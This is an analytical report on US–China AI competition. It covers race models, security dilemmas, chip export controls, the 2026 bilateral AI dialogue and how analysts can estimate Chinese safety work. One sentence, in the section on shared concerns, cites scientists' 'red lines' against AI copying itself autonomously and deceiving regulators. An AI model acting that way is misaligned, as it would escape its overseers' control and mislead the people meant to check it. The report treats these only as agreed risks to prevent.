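**chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × lead in score))**

Here exp is the exponential function and m is the "decisiveness" of the race, or how reliably a small lead results in victory. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 52% of the time if m is 1, 73% if m is 10 and 99% if m is 50. As m grows without limit, the leader's safety approaches D ÷ e, the same level as before.

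More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners is more likely to win. When states learn each other's capabilities, they may find they are far apart and compete less, or find they are close and drop their precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that openness is safer than secrecy unless the race is highly decisive.

In the plotted example, where enmity is 0.9, openness becomes the more dangerous option once m exceeds 6. At that point, the side with a lead of 0.1 wins only about 65% of the time, so the outcome still depends a lot on luck.

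The debate over whether a lead in AI would be decisive is now mostly about recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis of American technology controls, treats as central the question of whether fully automating this work would give the front-runner a decisive lead or have more gradual effects. If the lead would be decisive, the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues implies that news of a close race between the United States and China could itself be dangerous. Publishing good estimates should make the race safer if the effects would be gradual.

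Emery-Xu and colleagues also looked at races in which the loser's precautions matter as well as the winner's. This is more realistic for AI, since companies release their models whether or not they lead. Each state then gets only part of the benefit of its own caution, so two hostile states racing each other are both less careful and the overall risk rises.

The paper illustrates its main results with four historical cases, one for each combination of small or large gaps and public or secret capabilities. For example, South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret, and its rivals did not race to match it because they didn't know how far it had got. Four hand-picked cases can't test a theory, and the missile gap fits awkwardly. The paper uses it as an example of secrecy between states that were far apart in capability, but the United States was behind only in its own estimates, so the case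 is better evidence about false beliefs than about secrecy.

### How people and states behave when they are behind

People seem to take more risks when they are behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players in a simplified AI race chose unsafe development more often when they were behind. They also reacted to their opponent's last move, so one unsafe choice could provoke another. A country that wrongly believes it is behind may react the same way, although governments have more time and more advisers than the players did.

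The size of the gap also matters, but models differ on its effect. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a larger lead always lets the leader be more careful. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky technology races, a laggard that is only moderately hostile or not very capable avoids a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. But according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary, a larger gap makes the race more dangerous when enmity is high. Exaggerating the American lead could therefore make the United States more careful or China more desperate, and it is unclear which effect would be stronger.

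### Spirals of mistrust

The race models treat enmity as fixed, but misjudgments can also create it. The political scientist Jervis explains how in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* (2001). No world government can enforce agreements between states, so each state arms to protect itself. This makes other states less secure, and they arm in response. The first state mistakes this for hostility and arms further. Two countries that would both be content with the status quo can end up as enemies.

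In the race model, a leader in such a spiral overestimates its rival's enmity, or how much the rival would mind losing. With a lead of 0.4 and a rival whose enmity is actually 0.5, the leader could choose a safety level of 0.8, which carries a 20% risk of disaster. If it thinks the enmity is 0.8, it chooses a safety level of 0.5 and accepts a 50% risk.

AI offers many opportunities for such misunderstandings. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* argues that what one country considers reasonable hedging can look like aggression to another. A large new data centre could easily be misread this way.

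Jervis thinks rivals would avoid much conflict if each could see the other's real motives. But behaviour rarely reveals them, because a fearful state and an aggressive one may take the same steps. Assuming the best is also risky. Jervis points out that Stalin approved North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950 only because he was convinced the United States would not resist.

Better information can't end every spiral. Jervis describes a "deep" security dilemma, in which the two sides' security needs are incompatible even though neither wants to expand. If each side feels safe only with the larger army, they can't both feel safe. The same would be true if the United States and China each felt safe only with the best AI.

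### Why rivals don't simply tell each other

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) asked why states fight at all. War is costly, so there should nearly always be a settlement both sides would prefer to war.

Suppose two states are disputing $100, and a war would cost each of them $20. If both believe they have an even chance of winning, each expects $30 from fighting (half of $100, minus $20), so both would prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. But if both are certain they would win, each expects $80, and no split of $100 can give both that much.

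Some disagreement is harmless. In this example, the two sides can still settle as long as their estimates of their own chances add up to no more than 140%. Above that, sharing what they know would reveal a deal that both prefer.

According to Fearon, states have reasons to lie about their strength. They may exaggerate it to win concessions, or hide it so that a rival can't prepare. In July 1914, Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Germany's foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warning had little effect.

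A statement is more convincing if a bluffer would lose too much by making it. For a country's AI, the closest equivalent may be the release of a strong open-weight model. But the developer makes a large sacrifice to be believed, because it gives its technology away.

Fearon also identified a problem that honesty can't solve, which is that a state may be unable to promise convincingly that it won't exploit an advantage later. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong post, applies both of Fearon's explanations to superintelligent AI and treats this commitment problem as the more important one. If a country believes that its rival will soon have overwhelming power, an accurate estimate of when that will happen doesn't reassure it, and may even show how little time is left to attack.

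It also matters whether both sides know about a mistake. In *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2025) analyse rivals who sometimes misread each other's actions. The rivals eventually cooperate if misperceptions are public, but they can become trapped in conflict if misperceptions are private, because a state that doesn't know it has been misread can't understand why its rival turned hostile. A flawed evaluation of a Chinese model may therefore do less harm if it is published, because Chinese developers can read it and object.

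### Where the theories conflict

The theories have opposite implications for two countries that are nearly level. Armstrong and colleagues argue that telling them so could make the leader drop most of its precautions. Fearon's analysis suggests that an agreed estimate would help them find a deal. The theories differ largely because the teams in the race model can't negotiate, while Fearon's states can. Armstrong and colleagues accept that secrecy may interfere with the trust that agreements require.

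The race models also cover a different danger, accidents during development, whereas Fearon and Jervis write about war and hostility. Openness about capabilities could make war less likely while making an accident more likely.

For US–China competition in AI, the case for openness is stronger than the abstract of *Racing to the Precipice* suggests. Complete secrecy is impossible because so many models are public and each country already has estimates of the other. Without good information, the two countries would often rely on biased guesses, and in the worked example, errors of 0.2 in either direction raised the risk. The case for openness would be weaker if AI development became very decisive, or if the two countries could not negotiate at all.

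### Have estimates of China changed American policy?

Governments have acted on beliefs about a rival's technology. After Sputnik, President Eisenhower prioritised a delayed American satellite programme, and the United States launched its first satellite four months later. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Albert Einstein's later remark that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

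It is harder to find an AI policy that a different estimate of China would have changed. Officials who already see China as a rival have many reasons to restrict its access to technology. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, American concern about AI shifted in 2021–22 from misuse in general to China in particular. The first sweeping export controls on chips followed in October 2022, more than two years before the DeepSeek shock.

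The DeepSeek shock of January 2025 is the nearest thing to a natural experiment. Public estimates of Chinese AI rose within days, but the wider rivalry hardly changed. That April, the Trump administration halted sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with American export limits. Three months later it allowed them again, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. The new view of DeepSeek may have contributed to the halt, but it can't explain the reversal, since Chinese laboratories had not become less capable in the meantime.

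Anthropic's Dario Amodei did not change position either. In *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he noted that he had argued for stronger chip controls a few weeks before DeepSeek's success, and he repeated the argument. In December 2025, Chhabra (2025) told a Senate hearing that access to advanced chips was the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap. In its scenarios for 2028, Anthropic describes a large American lead in computing power and argues that the United States should avoid squandering it. Supporters of controls can use almost any estimate of the gap, arguing that a large one shows controls are working and a small one shows the country needs more of them. Opponents can just as easily argue that a large gap makes controls unnecessary and a small one shows that they have failed.

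### The chip rule of November 2026

On 15 November 2026, the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from getting around export controls by renting advanced American chips in other countries. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the first policy response to the Nvidia scandal, which involved a firm under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers.

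The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), gives the circumvention of existing controls as the reason for the rule and doesn't mention how close Chinese models are to American ones. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the chairman of the House committee on China said the rule would help protect America's lead in the AI race. A scandal seems to have determined when the rule was issued, even though rivalry was the justification for it.

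Estimates of China's access to American chips did change, however. Rhodium Group writes that the leaks behind the scandal exposed the scale on which these chips were reaching Chinese users. Two weeks after the rule, the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said that the government would tighten controls further if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China (Tao, 2026, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*). His statement is the clearest recent example of an official tying a decision to a finding about China, though the finding would be about chips rather than the ability of Chinese models.

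Estimates of Chinese chip production could matter just as much. Rhodium Group projected how many times more computing power the United States would have in 2030 than Chinese companies could use:

| American policy | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Looser: Chinese companies rent chips through American cloud firms | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement of controls | 17 times | 5 times |

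If Chinese chip production grows slowly, strict enforcement more than triples the American advantage compared with the looser policy. If it grows quickly, strict enforcement increases the advantage by only about two-thirds. An official who misjudges how fast Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers can expand could therefore greatly overestimate or underestimate what strict controls would achieve.

China's chip production also depends on what the United States does. Experts told AFP that the tighter restrictions give Beijing another reason to speed up its own chip production (Deccan Chronicle, *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs*, 2026), and Chinese analysts quoted by Tao also expect a faster shift to domestic chips. This resembles the spiral Jervis describes, although China had been trying to become self-sufficient in chips long before the new rule. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard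 (2026) asks how China would respond if the United States gained an overwhelming advantage, and criticises Amodei for not showing how a lead in AI models would turn into military dominance.

### Can the leader afford to slow down?

The size of the gap matters most directly when a leader considers giving up speed for safety, as in the race model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for improving AI capabilities more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. Amodei's first reason was how fast AI had advanced since the summer, so a new estimate of China's capabilities does not appear to have prompted the proposal.

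Amodei followed it in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which sets out principles for legislation and steps Anthropic is taking voluntarily. The company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and it has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

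Rhodium Group explains how a proposed speed limit on fully automated AI research leads to tougher policy on China. If the research is dangerous enough to justify a limit, the United States can accept one only if China slows down too, which becomes an argument for the strictest possible chip controls. Someone who thinks the American lead is large would see less need for those controls.

Suppose each day of waiting shortens the lead by a day. If the lead is three months, as general indices suggested in late 2026, a wait of 60 to 90 days would use up between two-thirds and all of it. If the lead is seven months, as one estimate for cybersecurity suggested, the same wait would use up roughly 30–40%. The real loss could be smaller, because a company can do other useful work while it waits, or larger, if the law requires a new wait for every model. Lawmakers who believe the lead is three months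 could reasonably reject a delay that would seem acceptable to those who believe it is seven.

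## Do wrong estimates hinder US–China coordination, and what corrects them?

Wrong estimates probably make coordination somewhat harder, but distrust, unclear official responsibilities and the dispute over chips explain more of the slow progress. No public evidence shows that a mistaken view of the other side's AI safety work decided what either government put on the agenda. Better translation and database access help researchers, but they can't reveal what a company or government keeps secret.

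### The talks of 2026

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Someone who worked on them for the Biden administration recalls, in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, that China at first rebuffed the idea, partly because of export controls. Later that year the two sides agreed that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons. They did not formally discuss AI risks again for about two years.

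Donald Trump visited Beijing on 13–15 May 2026, and China's foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The ministry did not say in its announcement what the dialogue would cover, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. China's ambassador in Washington spoke more broadly of a "race to the top" on safety.

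Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they took about 18 to begin. Chen's *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (2026) described them as the first official talks of Trump's second term devoted only to AI. On 20 September, Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York and discussed a channel for raising concerns about AI, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China as officials set stage* (2026). The exchanges took place during trade consultations, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called them candid and constructive.

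Xi Jinping then visited Washington. The two governments announced a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due in November, and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements, which are nearly identical except that the American text has "Super Intelligence (SI)" where the Chinese government's English text has "AI". Trump dislikes the term "AI" and wants to replace it, so the American wording does not mean that the talks are only about machines more capable than people. The White House said both leaders had agreed on the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text did not use it.

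In November, Bessent said the dialogue was meant to protect both countries from risks and prevent misunderstandings, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. As of 17 November, the next exchange had not taken place. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after a warning.

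Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen two days later. Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for coordination on safety, according to *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026). *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that the two leaders were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

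### What shaped the agenda?

The clearest misjudgement came in Geneva in 2024. The United States sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks in detail, while China sent foreign policy specialists who wanted export controls lifted. The Carnegie Endowment concludes that the two sides expected different conversations. They misread each other's aims rather than each other's AI safety work. China may have chosen its delegation deliberately, because chips mattered more to it.

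Beliefs about capability have had a more visible role. The Carnegie Endowment argued for talks partly because Chinese models would probably soon be as capable as American ones, and as dangerous. According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. Model tests in summer 2026 showed a small capability gap on general indices but did not show China ahead.

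Many people on both sides also doubt that the other is sincere about safety. Kimmel's *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety* cites a Chinese state media article that accused the United States of conflating AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire predicts that Beijing will not negotiate in good faith and recommends a narrow dialogue and "maximum pressure" through export controls. A more accurate count of Chinese safety papers would probably not change McGuire's view, because that view is about what Beijing wants from the talks.

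Chips are the main conflict of interest. An analysis from Fudan University predicts that the dialogue will lean towards trade issues, including export controls, because trade negotiators coordinate it. In one possible bargain, "chips for safety", the United States would relax its controls and China would promise stronger safety measures. Estimates of Chinese safety work could affect the terms. If American officials believe that Chinese companies do almost no testing, they may relax controls in exchange for tests that the companies already run. There is no public evidence that either government has made this calculation.

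Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* accepts that distrust and rivalry are fundamental but identifies fragmented bureaucracies as another obstacle. Without agencies that can evaluate models, set thresholds and authorise a response, leaders produce "a channel rather than a process". The incident channel has so far fit this description. Even specialists had to guess who would represent China. For example, Sheehan, in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, considered the state planning commission, the foreign ministry's arms control department and the finance ministry.

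### What the two countries' documents have in common

Countries that disagree about motives can overlook the risks they agree on. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for such agreement in 30 Chinese and 14 American documents collected in April 2024. These included government policies, technical standards, company white papers and papers introducing new models. They left out international declarations to learn what each country tells its own people.

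Researchers fluent in Chinese and English read the documents line by line in their original languages. They labelled 430 passages by type of risk or approach to governance. For each topic, two researchers separately graded how far the countries agreed, then resolved any disagreements by discussion. "Strong" meant that most or all of the material agreed, "moderate" that there were also key differences, and "weak" that most of the evidence pointed to different understandings or priorities.

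| Overlap | Risks | Approaches to governance |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Poor transparency for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and others |
| Moderate | Systems that fail in unusual conditions; bias; decisions nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Evaluations; adversarial testing; outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarking |
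| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; controls on data or computing power; liability; pilot schemes |

Agreement is weak on disclosure and risk assessment, although any deal that the two sides could check would need both.

Some of the moderate overlap is also less useful than it looks, because both countries want companies to evaluate models but often have different tests in mind. In his 2023 order on AI, President Biden asked how much AI would help someone build a chemical or biological weapon, compared with what the internet already offers. CAICT, the Chinese industry ministry's think tank, tested for hazardous chemicals as a type of illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. A model could do well on CAICT's test by refusing to answer, even if it had dangerous capabilities. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) found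 a similar difference in discussions of AI risk, which in China included content that "violates Socialist values".

Reading the originals avoids translation errors, but the choice of documents creates other problems. Of the American passages, 85% came from the executive branch, while 48% of the Chinese ones came from companies. Some apparent differences between the countries may therefore be differences between governments and companies. Much of the American material came from the Biden order, which Trump has since rescinded. The study also used Concordia AI's 2023 report on Chinese AI safety to help find Chinese documents, so documents that emphasise safety may be overrepresented.

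The overlap on dangerous capabilities may have grown since 2024. According to an article from Tsinghua University, leaders of frontier laboratories in both countries are converging on the importance of safety, though public statements are weaker evidence than tests. In unofficial talks, scientists from both countries had already agreed on "red lines" that included AI copying itself autonomously and deceiving regulators. Siddiqui and colleagues recommended that governments discuss how to keep advanced AI from non-state actors, the aim Bessent described a year later. There is no sign that their study influenced him, but it shows that analysts could identify the topic from public documents.

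### When proof helps an attacker

Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former US officials argue safety talks can give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That prospect also gives Beijing a reason to say little in the talks.

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman described this obstacle in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). An agreement to limit weapons needs enough transparency to reveal cheating, but the same information can help a rival attack. A deal is possible only if:

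**transparency needed to detect cheating ≤ transparency each side can safely allow**

In one of their cases, American agencies used United Nations weapons inspections in the 1990s to gather intelligence on Iraq, and the United States and Britain bombed the country in 1998. Iraq therefore had reason to obstruct inspectors even when it had no weapons to hide. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of a hidden arsenal, but searchers found no stockpiles after the 2003 invasion. Verification was easier for the United States and the Soviet Union when they agreed to limit missile launchers in 1972, because each could already count the other's launchers by satellite.

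Testing a closed AI model is harder to arrange safely. To show that a model can't carry out serious cyberattacks, its developer would have to let the rival's experts test it with its safeguards off. If the model could carry out such attacks, the experts would learn what it could do and perhaps how to get around the safeguards. The experts' questions would also reveal to the developer which dangers worry them, and the questions would no longer be secret.

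Open-weight models avoid much of this problem, since their developers have already accepted the risks of releasing them. But relying on them makes the exchange unequal, because the strongest American models are closed. AI Safety in China summarises the views of Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, who wants reciprocal exchanges on evaluation methods and says that China would not accept a framework that the United States defined alone.

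Correcting estimates of computing capacity can also expose information that a rival could use. Inspectors could replace Epoch AI's wide range for Huawei's Horinger site with an actual count of chips, but they would also learn about the site's power supply, layout and security, which would help a saboteur. A Chinese company that listed the American chips it rents abroad would show Washington which contracts to stop. Satellites could help check a limit on the number of very large data centres, but not a ban on using them for a particular kind of training. Inspectors checking such a ban might need records that reveal how a company trains its models.

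An incident channel requires much less transparency, because each side decides what to report. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University warns that one country could mistake a malfunction in the other's AI system for a deliberate attack, and a quick message could prevent that. But the other side may not believe the message, which may also reveal a weakness. The governments may have agreed on the channel so early partly because it requires little of them and is easy to announce.

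### What the remedies have achieved

Most existing remedies address language or local venues, and few do much about secrecy.

| Remedy | Barrier it lowers | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Restored database access | Local venues | Language, secrecy and the gaps in international databases |
| Funded translation | Language | Secrecy and the choice of documents |
| Bilingual reporting by Concordia AI | Language and local venues | Secrecy and the focus on safety |
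| Testing each other's released models | Secrecy about those models | Unreleased models and company practice |
| Joint testing exercises | Differences in test methods | Closed models, unless developers grant access |
| International AI Safety Report | Local venues | Secrecy |
| China's AI safety association | Not knowing whom to contact | Secrecy about companies and government |

Restored access to CNKI helps individual researchers check claims against Chinese sources, but international publication counts still lack its data.

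Siddiqui and colleagues read the Chinese originals but also cited English translations by CSET, Jeffrey Ding and China Law Translate, so readers who don't know Chinese can check part of the evidence. More money would produce more translations, but machine translation has already made rough versions cheap, so funders might achieve more by paying people to choose documents and explain how much authority each one carries.

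Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, helps correct some wrong estimates. Within a week of the May summit, it had summarised the views of several Chinese experts and distinguished them from official policy. On 23 September, the day before Trump hosted Xi in Washington, it covered version 3.0 of TC260's safety framework, which gave English-language readers a recent account of official Chinese thinking. It is not known whether American negotiators used it. Relying on one organisation is risky, because its choice of subjects can influence many studies that seem independent, and may have influenced the sample used by Siddiqui and colleagues.

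Model testing has corrected estimates most reliably, at least on capability. American and British testers could measure how far Kimi K3 trailed on cybersecurity without relying on Moonshot's figures. When groups on both sides find the same weaknesses, as Shanghai AI Laboratory and Western laboratories did, neither side has to rely on the other's claims.

The US and China do not appear to have jointly tested a frontier model. The UK and US institutes tested Kimi K3 together, but they are close allies. In 2024 China did not belong to the international network of AI safety institutes, which runs joint exercises. Xiao suggests technical exchanges on evaluation and "joint or parallel" exercises on AI risks. Parallel testing of an open-weight model could be a practical start. Each country would run the same agreed tests on its own computers and compare the results, so neither would have to expose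 a closed model. The comparison would reveal differences in method, but little about the systems that worry each side most.

The International AI Safety Report gives both countries a common reference. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. About 30 governments, including those of China and the United States, nominated members to a panel that advised on the first full edition, published in January 2025. In May 2026, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading Chinese foreign policy think tank, cited the report when arguing that AI capabilities were advancing rapidly and that managing the risks had become a global issue. The citation shows that the report reaches Chinese policy experts, but it doesn't show that the report changed anyone's views.

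China's AI Safety and Development Association, launched in 2025, could make contact easier because it gives foreign institutes a Chinese counterpart to approach. It brings together existing Chinese institutions and, according to the Carnegie Endowment in 2025, mainly represents China in international discussions. But trade officials have led the government talks, and the association is not a regulator that can order companies to release test results. Its existence is better evidence that China wants a voice on AI safety than of how much testing takes place there.

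### A procedure for making an estimate

Analysts can avoid many of these errors without new data or anyone's permission. Suppose an analyst wants to count the papers Chinese institutions published on a narrow safety topic in one year. The numbers in this example are invented.

1. **State the corpus and its language.** The analyst finds 200 papers in a database that requires an English title or abstract. The result is "200 papers with English text in this database", along with the search terms and date, and not "200 Chinese papers".
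2. **Give a range.** If the database covers between 40% and 80% of the relevant papers, the total is between 250 (200 ÷ 0.8) and 500 (200 ÷ 0.4).
3. **Test the range against a source in the other language.** A search of a Chinese database finds 150 papers, 60 of which are already on the English list. The two lists together contain 290 different papers, so the lower estimate of 250 was too low. The English database has 60 of the 150 papers, or 40%, which again gives a total of 500. But the Chinese database probably favours papers that English databases miss, so 500 is likely to be too high. The new range is 290 to 500.
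4. **Separate "not found" from "not done".** Neither search can find unpublished work, so the range covers only published papers.

The last step matters even more for company safety tests. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that a company tests whether its models can help with biological weapons, then searches for published results and finds none. How far the analyst should lower that estimate depends on how often companies publish such tests and how likely the search is to find them. In the table, an English search is assumed to find half of all published results, and a search in both English and Chinese is assumed to find all of them.

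| Share of companies with tests that publish them | Chance the company tests, after an English search finds nothing | After a search in both languages finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 46% | 41% |
| 90% | 35% | 9% |

Searching in Chinese makes a large difference when nearly all companies publish their tests, but if most keep them private, an analyst can learn little about whether a test took place, even from a perfect search in both languages. Analysts should therefore estimate how common disclosure is before drawing conclusions from a lack of published results.

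The accurate wording is usually "no published test found in English or Chinese by this date". The claim "the company does not test for this" needs stronger evidence, such as the company's own admission or a finding by a regulator with access to its records.
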